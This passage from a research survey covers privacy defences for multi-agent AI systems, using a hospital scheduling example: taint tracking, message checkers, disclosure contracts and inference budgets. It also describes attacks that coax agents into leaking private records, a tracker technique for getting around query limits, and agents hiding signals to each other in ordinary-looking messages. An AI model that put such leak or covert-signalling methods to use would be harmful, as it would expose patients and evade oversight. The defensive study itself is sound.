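The rule guarantees zero leaks as long as the list of columns is complete. When Sangaraju and Vissa deliberately left columns out, the leaks disappeared only once 75% to 90% of the information was present. Database queries name their columns, so software can usually compile the list. A model's summary has no such list, so the safe fallback is to assume that it depends on everything in the context. The system also doesn't stop anyone from inferring incomes from a correlated column.

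### Tracing rewritten facts after the event

Instead of labelling everything the model might have used, an auditor can examine the finished log and ask what it did use. NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe, does this for three kinds of flow. In the hospital they would look like this:

- In explicit propagation, the content of the medical file appears in a message, perhaps reworded, such as "she has infusions on Tuesdays".
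- In implicit influence, the file changes what an agent does without appearing in the message. An agent proposes Thursday because of the treatment on Tuesday.
- In asynchronous reuse, an agent saves something from the file in June, and another agent uses it in September.

NeuroTaint builds a graph of every source, tool call and memory entry, and saves it between sessions. When data reaches a sink, it compares the outgoing text with each source connected to that sink:

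1. It looks for a unique marker that it had added to the source, which catches exact copying.
2. It measures the longest sequence of characters the two texts share, in order but not necessarily side by side, and divides by the length of the shorter text. A ratio of 0.15 is normally enough to raise a flag.
3. It converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and flags a similarity of 0.60 or more.
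4. It repeats the comparison with small pieces of the source, because one relevant paragraph has little effect on the similarity score of a long document.
5. If nothing matches, it replaces the source with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If not, it reports implicit influence.

Only the last step could connect "Thursday at ten" to a treatment on Tuesday, because the two texts have almost nothing in common. It relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done and on the model's estimate of its own confidence.

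Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data flowed from a source to a sink. They scored each system by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that were correct) with recall (the share of real flows that it flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522. The breakdown explains more than the totals do.

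| Kind of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text reworded several times | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No flow, though source and sink both occur | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow, but the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |

Repeated rewording was the most common cause of NeuroTaint's misses. Each version moved further from the original until the similarity fell below the threshold. NeuroTaint also wrongly flagged every scenario in which the message only shared a topic with the source. If a hospital agent sent the optician a public leaflet on dry eyes during chemotherapy, NeuroTaint would probably trace it to the patient's file.

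The comparison disadvantages FIDES, which has to decide before an action whether a flow is possible. Most of its false alarms came from scenarios that contained both a source and a sink, where a flag is reasonable for a system meant to prevent leaks. It missed most flows across sessions because its labels did not outlast a session, a gap that SPA closes by storing labels with the data. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may indicate a fault in the test set-up. The comparison may also have favored NeuroTaint. Cai and colleagues raised the similarity threshold to 0.95 under what they call safe-control policies, which would have suppressed false alarms if those were the policies for scenarios without a flow.

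NeuroTaint runs after messages are sent, so it can't stop a message to the optician. The hospital could still use it to test its agents on invented patients or to find secrets that have spread into internal memory. It needs the complete log, including the protected facts, so it has to run inside the compartment. It would also correctly flag every properly chosen appointment as influenced by the medical file, and someone would still have to decide whether the influence was authorized.

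### Comparing a message with the protected records

FlowSeal, the system described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), makes the comparison before the message leaves. It uses labels to decide when a message needs checking and a language model to decide whether the message reveals anything. Each private record is labeled with its owner and the parties entitled to it, which FlowSeal can take from existing data such as document permissions. A summary of several records inherits the restrictions of all of them.

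Ordinary code then intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to banned ones. For anyone else, it collects the records that the recipient isn't entitled to and gives them, with the proposed message, to a separate model. That model receives none of the conversation, so a persuasive request can't influence it through the agent's context. It must answer "blocked" if the message reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases, summarizes or otherwise derives from a record, and "safe" if not.

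Across eight kinds of attack, in which outsiders tried to talk an agent into disclosing private records, between 0% and 3.3% of the private items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, against 75.9% with the best of five defences based on prompts. Shim and colleagues also changed parts of the system one at a time, using an attack that disguised the request as shared work:

| Version | Private items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
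|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No interception, instructions only | 28.4% | 81.2% |

The second row shows extreme label creep. Labels alone protected the secrets about as well as the full system did, but no task succeeded because every recipient was unknown and the simulated owners ignored requests for permission. The checker made the system usable by recognizing which messages were unrelated to the records.

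FlowSeal's proof of secrecy holds unless the checker wrongly labels a message "safe", and Shim and colleagues name paraphrase as the checker's main failure. The checker also sometimes blocks messages that mention a record without revealing its contents. In tests where the owner would have agreed to the disclosure, FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of the private items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four other defences, because the agent asked for permission less often. As a result, a dentist who needs to know about a patient's chemotherapy might not be told.

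The hospital's appointment doesn't fit the checker's rule well. The checker receives the treatment dates and the sentence "Thursday the 12th at ten is fine". Strictly, the rule forbids the sentence, because the agent used the dates to choose the time. But nothing in the two texts shows that, so the checker may well pass it. It could pass fifty such sentences in a row, because it examines each message separately.

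### Whether rewriting hides a secret

A common precaution is to remove the sensitive words and describe the rest more vaguely. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* tests how much this hides from an observer who reads the messages. In one of its scenarios, a personnel agent asks a colleague to prioritize an employee whose residence depends on a work visa. The redacted message omits the visa but still gives a renewal deadline, contact with a sponsor and escalation to a manager as reasons for urgency, and an observer can infer the employee's visa situation from these details.

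The paper's paraphrase audit used 480 such cases. The researchers paired every telling fact by hand with a paraphrase that used different vocabulary. Excess attacker accuracy was 53.3 percentage points with the original facts and still 30.8 points with the paraphrases. It was 2.9 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero, when messages were built only from a short list of authorized fields in a format that didn't depend on the secret.

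Even the fall from 0.533 to 0.308 may overstate the protection. If every fact has its own paraphrase, anyone who knows the pairs can reverse them. In terms of mutual information, with S the secret, M the message and *f* a reversible rewording,

I(S; *f*(M)) = I(S; M).

The paraphrases removed no information under that condition. The lower score shows only that this observer found them harder to interpret, and a stronger model might do better. Rewriting hides a secret when it gives different secrets the same wording. "A medical appointment" could mean chemotherapy, physiotherapy or a blood test, whereas "an infusion every other week" leaves few possibilities. The audit used a fixed set of pairs, so it doesn't measure how much a model's free summaries would reveal. Those summaries could reveal less if they leave facts out.

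The paper also ran 100 tasks on the framework LangGraph with several ways of preparing a message. The results show how hard it is to hide a secret and still give the receiver what it needs:

| How the sender prepared the message | Receiver's requirements met | Excess attacker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted the private label | 100% | 0.470 |
| Reworded it to suit the context | 100% | 0.310 |
| Followed an instruction to send the minimum | 100% | 0.300 |
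| Used one fixed, vague description | 61% | 0.040 |
| Confirmed receipt only | 32% | 0.010 |
| Filled a fixed format with authorized fields | 100% | 0.000 |

The last method did well partly because the receiver needed only a route for the request, a brief reason or a few named fields. Somebody had to specify in advance which fields were authorized for each need.

### Sending the least revealing message that works

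In a second paper, *MNC*, the same five researchers (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turn this into a general procedure called Minimum-Necessary Communication. It chooses the least revealing message that still lets the receiver do its job, and attaches rules for what may happen to the message afterwards.

The rules form a contract with six parts:

*c* = (*p*, *r*, F, ℓ, φ, μ)

Suppose the records agent has to give the orchestrator a time for the glasses fitting. The hospital could issue this contract:

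| Part | Meaning | For the glasses fitting |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Purpose | Book the fitting |
| *r* | Recipient | The orchestrator |
| F | Fields the message may contain | Suitable times |
| ℓ | Lifetime | Until the optician answers |
| φ | Where the message may go next, including logs | The booking agent only |
| μ | Whether memory may store it (1 or 0) | 0, since only a booked time is worth keeping |

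A reference monitor checks each operation against the contract, using the sender, recipient, purpose, channel, content and time. It checks again whenever an agent tries to forward the message, log it, save it or read it from memory. Anything derived from the message gets a contract of its own, marked here with a prime, which can only be as strict or stricter:

F′ ⊆ F, φ′ ⊆ φ, ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, μ′ ≤ μ

If the orchestrator restates the time in its own words, the new sentence still can't go into shared memory. But the monitor controls only channels that pass through it. Once the optician's booking agent receives the time, the shop can keep it indefinitely.

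To choose the message, the application first produces a finite list of candidates, D*c*. The system discards those that break the contract or don't give the receiver enough to work with, and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk from the rest:

*d*\* = arg min R(*d*; H, Z) over all *d* in D*c* with valid(*d*) = 1 and need(*d*, *p*, *r*) = 1

R is the estimated risk, H the history of earlier messages and Z the public information. For the fitting, the candidates might be:

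| Candidate message | Allowed by the contract? | Enough to book? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thursday the 12th at ten, as Tuesdays are for chemotherapy" | No | Yes | Discarded |
| "Any day except alternate Tuesdays" | No | Yes | Discarded |
| "A suitable time exists" | No | No | Discarded |
| "Thursday the 12th at ten or Friday the 13th at two" | Yes | Yes | Riskier |
| "Thursday the 12th at ten" | Yes | Yes | Sent |

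"Minimum necessary" therefore means the least revealing sufficient message on the developer's list. If the developer forgot to include a message with a single time, the system would send two times. Xu and colleagues state this limit and don't expect a model to find the best wording by itself.

#### What the contract adds

They tested the method on 200 of Juneja and colleagues' negotiation scenarios with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5), for a total of 600 runs per policy. Five observers tried to guess the secret, and the table gives the result of the most successful one.

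| Policy | Tasks completed | Excess attacker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 37.3% | 0.326 |
| Reference monitor alone | 40.2% | 0.246 |
| Reworded messages, no contract | 32.5% | 0.063 |
| Short receipts only | 52.8% | 0.035 |
| Minimum-Necessary Communication | 56.7% | 0.035 |
| With a disclosure budget | 47.3% | 0.026 |
| With a budget and a trusted broker | 37.8% | 0.017 |

Agents completed more tasks with the contract than when they shared everything. Revealing less was not enough to raise the completion rate, since rewording messages lowered it, as did adding a budget or a broker to the contract. The contract probably helped because small models handle long messages badly, and a prepared candidate gives them the relevant point directly. Short receipts brought much of the same benefit. A frontier model that can handle the full context might gain nothing, so the privacy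 results are more likely to carry over to such models than the gain in completed tasks.

Short receipts also leaked no more than the full method. The contract adds protection later, when an agent reuses the message. In a test where every policy sent the same text, 99.9% of forbidden uses, such as forwarding the message or reading it after it had expired, succeeded with rewording alone. This is expected, because rewording can't prevent reuse. With the contract, 0.4% succeeded, and 99.6% of legitimate deliveries still arrived. A plain reference monitor did almost as well, letting 0.8% of forbidden uses succeed.

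A smaller test of 50 scenarios from *AgentLeak* showed that the agent shouldn't write the final message either. When a model wrote it within the contract's limits, only 64% of the tasks succeeded. The rest failed because the model made formatting errors or copied values wrongly. When software assembled the message from the authorized fields, every task succeeded. A search for forbidden values found no leaks in either case, though such a search can miss reworded values.

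#### The disclosure budget

Several harmless messages can add up to a revealing one, so a second version keeps a running account. It estimates how well an observer could guess the secret from all the messages so far, *r̂*(H, Z), and charges each new message for the increase:

ΔR(*d*) = max{0, *r̂*(H ⊕ *d*, Z) − *r̂*(H, Z)}

Here H ⊕ *d* is the history with the new message added. No single charge may exceed a limit ε, and the total may not exceed a budget B. A message that makes the secret harder to guess has a charge of zero, so it does not reduce the total.

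Suppose the hospital sets B at 0.20 for the optician, and the estimated risk starts at 0.05. The first proposed time raises the risk to 0.09, an increase of 0.04. An answer about another date raises it to 0.17, an increase of 0.08. A third answer would raise it to 0.30, an increase of 0.13. The increases would then total 0.25, which exceeds B, so the system doesn't send the third answer.

Xu and colleagues tried five budgets, again with 600 runs each:

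| Budget B | Tasks completed | Excess attacker accuracy | Runs in which the system declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 0.012 | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 0.021 | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 0.035 | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 0.048 | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 0.062 | 4.7% |

In some runs of this test, agents could also hand work to a broker, which may be why the figures differ from those in the main comparison. They chose 0.5 as the balanced setting. At that setting the agents leaked as much as they did under the contract alone and completed slightly fewer tasks, so the budget brought no benefit in these negotiations. A budget makes more sense when the same observer comes back repeatedly, as the optician's agent might. Xu and colleagues report that it reduced the leakage that built up in repeated scheduling.

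The budget is also a weaker guarantee than a limit on bits, which holds no matter who reads the message. The amount deducted from the budget depends on an estimate of what an observer could infer, so an observer who knows more about cancer treatment than the estimator does could learn the secret before the budget runs out.

#### Tasks with no safe short answer

Sometimes the receiver needs the private information itself, or something close to it. A dentist planning an extraction, for example, needs more than the appointment time. Xu and colleagues wrote 400 cases in which the receiver needs evidence derived from private data and a short receipt is not always enough. When no candidate is acceptable, the system can decline, ask the user for approval, or pass the private part of the work to a trusted broker, which returns only an authorized result.

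| Policy | Tasks completed | Cases exposing forbidden information | Declined | Passed to the broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 86.5% | 58.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Reference monitor alone | 82.8% | 49.2% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Reworded messages, no contract | 74.5% | 19.4% | 12.4% | 0% |
| Short receipts only | 69.2% | 12.6% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Minimum-Necessary Communication | 68.4% | 4.2% | 22.8% | 0% |
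| With a disclosure budget | 64.1% | 2.9% | 28.3% | 0% |
| With a budget and a trusted broker | 80.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 41.6% |

The version with a broker recognized 95.1% of the cases that had no safe short answer, and completed nearly as many tasks as agents that shared everything. But in the negotiations, the broker lowered the completion rate. Agents often could not fit its answer into their plans, which caused 293 failures in 600 runs, compared with 102 under the contract alone. Using the broker also took 41% longer than sharing everything.

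A broker has to see the secret to do its work, so the broker belongs inside the compartment. The hospital's records agent could act as the dentist's broker and return only the dates when an extraction would be safe. If the dentist must also choose an anaesthetic or plan for slow healing, those dates are not enough, and the patient or a doctor would have to approve telling the dentist about the chemotherapy.

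## Working out withheld facts from indirect cues

An agent can learn a fact that nobody has told it. The optician's booking agent can learn about the chemotherapy from any cue that is more common among patients who have the treatment than among those who don't.

Suppose 5% of the patients the hospital sends to the optician are having chemotherapy. Of these, 80% are unavailable on alternate Tuesdays, compared with 2% of the others. Let C mean that a patient has chemotherapy, and A that the patient shows this pattern of absences. Bayes' rule gives the probability of C for someone who has seen A:

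P(C | A) = P(A | C) × P(C) / [P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)]

= (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.040 / 0.059 ≈ 68%

Among 1,000 patients, 50 have chemotherapy and 40 of them show the pattern. Of the other 950, 19 show it. So 40 of the 59 patients with the pattern have chemotherapy.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before seeing the pattern, the odds of chemotherapy are 1 to 19. The pattern is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40 times as common among patients who have the treatment, and multiplying by this likelihood ratio raises the odds to 40 to 19. Each further cue multiplies the odds by its own ratio, provided it is independent of the earlier cues within each group. If half of chemotherapy patients and a tenth of the others ask to avoid a crowded waiting room, that request has a ratio of 5 and raises the odds to 200 to 19, a probability of 91%.

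A cue that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and gives the observer no information, however suspicious it looks. The ratio also depends on what the observer already knows. If the patient is retired and the observer knows of no other regular commitments, the pattern might occur in only 0.1% of similar people without chemotherapy. The ratio is then 800, and the probability that the patient is having chemotherapy is 98%.

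### Trackers in statistical databases

Database researchers studied this problem in the 1970s. A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as how many patients have a disease, but is supposed to keep each person's record private. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that even harmless-looking statistics contain traces of the data behind them, and that anyone who correlates enough of them can infer facts about an individual.

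*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed how to get around an obvious protection, which is to refuse queries about very small groups. In the paper's model, each record has characteristics, such as a job and a year of birth, and one or more confidential values. A query names some characteristics, and the database returns a statistic for the matching records, usually a sum. A tracker is a set of permitted queries whose answers together give the answer to a forbidden one.

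Suppose the hospital's database refuses any query that matches fewer than ten patients. Someone knows that a certain patient is the only teacher on file who was born in 1961, and asks two questions:

| Query | Matching patients | Chemotherapy sessions this year |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 40 | 31 |
| Teachers not born in 1961 | 39 | 5 |

The difference is 26 sessions, or one every two weeks, and all of them belong to that patient.

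*Secure Databases* (1979) explains why tracking the flow of information doesn't prevent someone from working out withheld facts. Such controls record where data came from but have "no notion of a history of information already given out". FIDES has the same weakness when it checks each short answer separately.

*Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2014) notes that checking every new query against a history of all earlier ones takes a lot of computing, and that several people can stay within their individual limits and then combine their answers. Adding random noise to the answers helps only if there is enough of it. *QueryCheetah* (2024) describes a 2003 attack that reconstructed a database of *n* records from about *n* log² *n* noisy answers, each about a random group, when the noise was no larger than about √*n*. Researchers have since automated the search for such attacks.

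*Confidentiality enforcement by hybrid control of information flows* (2017) describes the observer in these attacks formally. The observer starts with a set of possible states of the system, rules out those that conflict with each new observation, and never forgets. If K(*t*) is the set still possible at time *t*, then for any later time *t′*

K(*t′*) ⊆ K(*t*)

A team of agents that continually answers questions resembles a statistical database, except that nobody has defined in advance which questions it will accept.

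### Combining answers from several agents

Dividing knowledge among agents makes it harder for one agent to disclose a secret, but an outsider can question all of them. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests this in 119 scenarios where each agent holds a table that seems harmless by itself. For example, one table might match customer numbers to names, another might match the numbers to purchases, and a third might list insurance claims. By joining the tables, an attacker could find that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and infer that he was worried about his heart.

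The scenarios also included harmless conclusions that someone could reach only by combining answers. A good defence had to allow these while blocking the sensitive ones. Patil and colleagues proposed two:

- In the theory-of-mind defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and might be trying to find out, and refuses if its answer would complete a sensitive inference.
- In the collaborative defence, agents pool their records of past questions and answers and vote on each new question. A single vote to block is enough.

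They compared these with three simpler methods. In the first, the agent reasoned step by step without further help. In the second, it also had a list of sensitive combinations and the history of earlier questions. In the third, one agent voted several times, and again a single vote to block was enough. Each cell below gives the share of sensitive inferences blocked, followed by the share of harmless inferences that succeeded.

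| Method | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1%, 68.9% | 34.1%, 65.9% | 70.5%, 63.6% |
| With the list and history | 29.8%, 64.4% | 39.1%, 73.9% | 92.1%, 64.0% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8%, 57.1% | 96.6%, 52.9% | 94.2%, 61.6% |
| Repeated votes by one agent | 97.1%, 57.4% | 92.7%, 61.0% | 81.1%, 65.6% |
| Collaborative vote | 86.5%, 70.2% | 89.9%, 69.7% | 88.0%, 66.3% |

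With reasoning alone, Qwen3-32B let through 68.9% of the sensitive inferences and the same share of the harmless ones, so it wasn't distinguishing between them. Neither was Gemini, which let through 65.9% of each. Both new defences blocked most sensitive inferences, and the collaborative vote interfered less with harmless ones.

Patil and colleagues conclude that the collaborative vote gives the best balance, but it has the highest average of the two percentages only for Gemini. For Qwen, repeated votes by one agent did slightly better. For GPT-5, the list and history did about as well as either new defence, which suggests that a strong model mainly needs a list of sensitive combinations and a record of what it has already disclosed. Even in the best result, Gemini with the collaborative vote handled both halves of a sensitive-and-harmless pair correctly in only 61.8% of cases.

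The attacker was always Qwen3-32B, and Patil and colleagues gave it a correct plan for combining the tables. A real attacker would have to find that plan, so the test favored the attacker in this respect. But a stronger model might phrase its questions better or change course after a refusal.

The collaborative defence also conflicts with need-to-know. Its pooled history gives every agent the other agents' answers, which are the pieces an attacker would want to combine. In the hospital, the calendar agent might then work out the treatment from questions addressed to the records agent. Keeping the history inside the compartment would be safer, and a reference monitor there could use it to approve or refuse each answer.

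### Facts and forms that remain after redaction

A single message can also contain enough cues to reveal a secret, as the renewal deadline and the sponsor did in the visa example from *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows*. The paper describes a less obvious cue in the sender's choice among several acceptable messages.

| How the sender prepares the message | What the receiver gets | What can reveal the visa |
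|---|---|---|
| No editing | The visa dependency and a renewal deadline | The fact itself |
| Redaction | The deadline, sponsor contact and escalation to a manager | The combination of facts |
| Choice by estimated risk | Sometimes a bare receipt, sometimes a vague reason | Which of the two arrives |
| Selection-invariant compiler | A note that the route requires coordination by personnel staff | Only what the authorized fields reveal |

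In the third row, neither message mentions anything private. But if the sender uses the receipt mainly for employees with visa problems, because giving a reason seems too risky in their case, the receipt becomes a cue that an employee has a visa problem. The sender creates this leak by trying to choose the safest message in each case.

The compiler, which is software that assembles messages, prevents this by ignoring the secret when it chooses a form:

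1. It verifies what the receiver needs, such as a route, a brief reason or certain named fields, and looks up which fields the policy authorizes for that need. Nothing the receiver writes can add to the list.
2. It takes only those fields from the sender's data.
3. It chooses the form of the message from the need and the policy alone. It may vary the form at random, but must make the random choice before it reads the private data.
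4. It checks that the message meets the need. If not, it sends a fixed refusal or passes the request to someone else.

#### What the theorem conditions on

Let S be the secret, O the public information, A the list of authorized fields and X their values. Let Z be everything the receiver observes, including a refusal. The paper proves that

I(S; Z | O, X, A) = 0

Someone who already has the public information and all the authorized values learns nothing more about the secret from the message Z. For any given O, X and A, the values in the message are fixed, and its form and the decision to send it depend only on those three things and on random choices unrelated to the secret.

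The condition on X is a major limitation. If the policy authorizes the renewal deadline, the compiler will send it, and the theorem doesn't limit what the receiver can infer from it. In the hospital, X includes "Thursday the 12th at ten", which depends on the treatment dates. The compiler would keep the wording from revealing anything more, but it can't make the time itself less informative. The theorem also assumes that the policy's author didn't look at this patient's secret when writing it.

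#### How much observers recovered

The researchers tested redaction on 900 cases from procurement, healthcare and personnel work. Each field had four possible secrets, so a blind guess would be right about 25% of the time. A classifier given only the public information was right 26.1% of the time. When it was also given the redacted messages, it was right every time, an excess attacker accuracy of 0.738.

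That figure is close to a worst case because each message contained three of the five stock facts for its secret, and the classifier had trained on 2,400 cases that used the same facts. Four language models that tried to infer the secret from redacted messages gained less, between 0.107 and 0.260, but redaction still left useful cues for every observer tested.

To test the effect of form alone, the researchers built a selector that knew the true secret and picked the message with the lowest estimated leakage. An observer who read its messages gained 0.225, and still gained 0.207 after the researchers masked case-specific words and made all the messages the same length. No real system would have this selector's knowledge, so the experiment shows that the choice of form can leak information but doesn't measure how much it leaks in practice. The compiler's messages gave observers no measurable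 advantage.

In a further test of 600 cases, the attacker asked four rounds of questions, basing each new round on all the replies so far, and then tried to name the secret.

| How the sender prepared its replies | Secret recovered | Cumulative excess accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | 77% | 0.490 |
| Instruction to send the minimum | 70% | 0.340 |
| One fixed, vague description | 17% | 0.040 |
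| Receipt only | 8% | 0.010 |
| Compiler | 4% | 0.000 |

The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact figures. If every method started from the same public information, subtracting the second column from the first should give the same baseline in each row, but the result ranges from 4 to 36 percentage points. The ranking suggests that instructions and redaction fail under repeated questions, while replies whose form and content are fixed in advance protect withheld facts much better.

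### Refusals and other behavior

A refusal is a cue whenever the decision to refuse depends on the secret. Suppose that for most days the calendar agent says whether the patient is free, but for days blocked for medical reasons it answers "I can't discuss that". An optician's agent that asks about each Tuesday then learns both the pattern and that the reason is medical, whereas a plain "not free" would have concealed the reason.

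The remedy is to apply the same rule to every patient. If the agent refuses all questions about reasons, even when the reason is as harmless as a haircut, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely whatever the reason and gives no evidence about it. The compiler follows this principle because it decides whether to send its fixed refusal using only public information and authorized values. Agents that judge each question individually, like those in the theory-of-mind defence, may reveal something each time they decide that an answer would be dangerous.

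Tool calls can reveal withheld facts in the same way. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) considers a service whose users share a budget for searches and other tools. A user who gets fewer tool calls than usual for a familiar kind of question can infer that someone else is using the service heavily. In the hospital, the records agent might consult a drug-interaction service only for patients on chemotherapy. The company that runs that service would then learn something about a patient just from receiving a query, even if the query contained no diagnosis.

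To save time, some agents start tool calls before they know whether they will need the results. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) points out that an abandoned call still informs whoever received it. The agent can discard the result but can't erase the provider's log. Read-only permission doesn't help, because it only stops the agent from changing data, and the agent can still reveal its interests by requesting data. A privacy check therefore has to run before the call is sent.

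Agents could also deliberately hide signals to one another in ordinary-looking messages, which Reid and colleagues list as a risk of multi-agent systems.

### Inferring personal attributes from a record

Language models make this kind of inference easy because they have broad general knowledge of which facts go together. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that might infer a user's income from a conversation about vacation plans.

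In one case from *PrivacyPeek* (2026), an agent needs to report a customer's loyalty points and the overall status of their deliveries. The agent also opens the list of individual purchases, which includes prenatal vitamins, maternity clothes and baby furniture. No record states that the customer is pregnant, so a search for "pregnant" would find nothing. *PrivacyPeek* scores the agent's access to records it didn't need separately from any later disclosure of what they imply. The unneeded access is much easier to detect, because an auditor can compare the records opened with those the task required.

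Researchers have begun to measure how much such records reveal as they grow. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) gives each simulated user 24 personal attributes and lets an agent with persistent memory serve that user. A model then reads the accumulated record and tries to infer the attributes. The leakage score is

leakage = attribute values inferred correctly / all attribute values

The main test uses the same model that served the user and gives it no outside information. A stronger model, or an observer who has met the user, might infer more.

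*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) applies the idea to records of tool calls and compares three observers. The first sees only the calls to a single server, the second sees every call in one task, and the third sees four tasks in different areas of life, linked by the user's identity. In the hospital example, the third observer would be a company that hosts the diary, the messages and the patient's travel bookings. It could learn far more than the optician without receiving a message about health.

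Some evidence suggests that longer conversations don't always keep leaking. Ogundoyin and Ikram followed 970 runs for up to 20 turns and counted the first time each protected value appeared. In what they call behavioral channels, the average number of values disclosed per run rose from 0.020 after one turn to 0.321 after twenty. But 60.5% of the first disclosures came in the second and third turns and only 22% in the last ten, and the researchers found no evidence of sustained accumulation.

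This count covers protected values disclosed in a run. A fortnightly schedule is revealed by a pattern across answers that may be months apart, and 20 turns of one conversation might contain only one of those answers. The hospital needs both an early check for plain disclosures and a long-term record of answers to detect patterns.

### Budgets for inference

An inference budget, like the disclosure budget in Minimum-Necessary Communication, is a running limit on how much an observer's guesses may improve. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) describes a system that enforces such a budget as an agent works.

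They measure the gain from a message as

L = log₂ [ max P(s | message) / max P(s) ]

where each maximum is the probability of the observer's best guess at the secret *s*. If the best guess was right with probability 1/8 before the message and 1/2 after it, L is two bits. The system handles each outgoing message as follows:

1. A small local model marks the parts that touch on a secret and proposes what to do with each. It can leave a part unchanged, make it less precise, replace it with a standard phrase, mask it or remove it. Paraphrasing is not an option, because a paraphrase that keeps the useful meaning keeps the leak as well.
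2. Ordinary code checks the model's work against the tool's known data fields and a set of written rules. It treats anything without a valid mark as highly sensitive, so an attacker who misleads the model usually causes a refusal, not a leak.
3. The code looks up a cost *c* for each part in a table and multiplies the total by a factor μ for the recipient. The factor is 1 for a service the task requires, 2 for one that may be curious and 4 for one an attacker may control.
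4. If the running total stays within the budget B, the message goes out. Otherwise the code tries a less revealing version, asks the user or refuses.

In symbols, for a task with *k* releases,

cost = μ × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ), and cost₁ + cost₂ + … + costₖ ≤ B

In Xie and Li's illustration, an agent buying a flight has a budget of 4.0 bits. Sending the airline a passenger's name uses 1.2 bits and the date of birth 1.4, for a total of 2.6, which is within the budget. Sending both to a flight-search broker, which doesn't need them, would use 5.2 bits and exceed the budget.

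They compared OCELOT with other defences on 500 simulated tasks:

| System | Leakage | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.31 bits | 91.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.52 bits | 62.3% |
| RTBAS, which also controls information flow | 1.18 bits | 80.5% |
| PrivacyChecker, which judges each release separately | 1.97 bits | 86.1% |

When an attacker combined everything an agent had released with public information, it recovered the secret 4.2% of the time with OCELOT, 9.7% with CaMeL, and between 27.3% and 64.8% with the four other defences. When eight recipients pooled what they had received from OCELOT, they recovered the secret 11.9% of the time. On 200 tasks that people had written and labelled independently of OCELOT's rules, leakage was higher, at 0.61 bits, and OCELOT completed 85.4% of the tasks.

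#### Where the charges can be wrong

The total charge can never exceed the budget, because ordinary code does the arithmetic, but only testing can show whether the charges are high enough. Xie and Li set them by having two language models guess secrets from sample messages, then checked them with two stronger models. When the stronger models did the guessing, 92.1% of releases leaked no more than their charge. The excess was usually small, averaging 0.06 bits in the worst categories, but one of those categories was less precise versions of diagnoses, which a hospital would often want to send. Adding a safety margin and a second check raised the share of releases that stayed within their charge to 95.3%.

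The formula itself can miss the inference from absences. Before seeing the pattern, the observer's best guess is that the patient does not have chemotherapy, which is right with probability 95%. Afterwards the best guess is that the patient does, with probability 68%. The formula gives

log₂ (0.68 / 0.95) ≈ −0.5

which counts as no gain, although the probability of the secret has risen almost fourteenfold. OCELOT normally avoids this by assuming that all values of the secret are equally likely at first. With a starting probability of 50%, the pattern raises the probability of chemotherapy to 97.6%, and the gain is 0.96 bits. A hospital that replaced the default with realistic figures would need a different measure, such as the rise in the probability of the sensitive value itself. Here that is log₂ (0.68 / 0.05) ≈ 3.8 bits.

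The budget also has to suit the secret. Four bits allow the best guess to become up to 16 times as likely to be right, which is a sensible limit for a date of birth but enough to disclose the day of a fortnightly treatment. OCELOT also starts a new budget for each task, so the hospital would have to keep one budget for each patient-observer pair across all bookings.

#### Budgets for each agent in a chain

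Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, give each agent its own budget. They study a chain of N agents in which each passes its output to the next. Agent *i* has a secret Sᵢ and an output Oᵢ, and its budget εᵢ limits how much that output reveals about its own secret:

I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

They assume that the secrets are independent and that an earlier secret can influence a later agent only through the messages passed along. Under these assumptions they prove that

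I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2^(N−1) ε₁ + 2^(N−2) ε₂ + … + ε_N

Under this bound, if five agents in a chain are each limited to leaking 0.1 bits, the final output could reveal up to 3.1 bits. Asif and Amiri conclude that leaks grow exponentially along the chain and that the earliest agents matter most.

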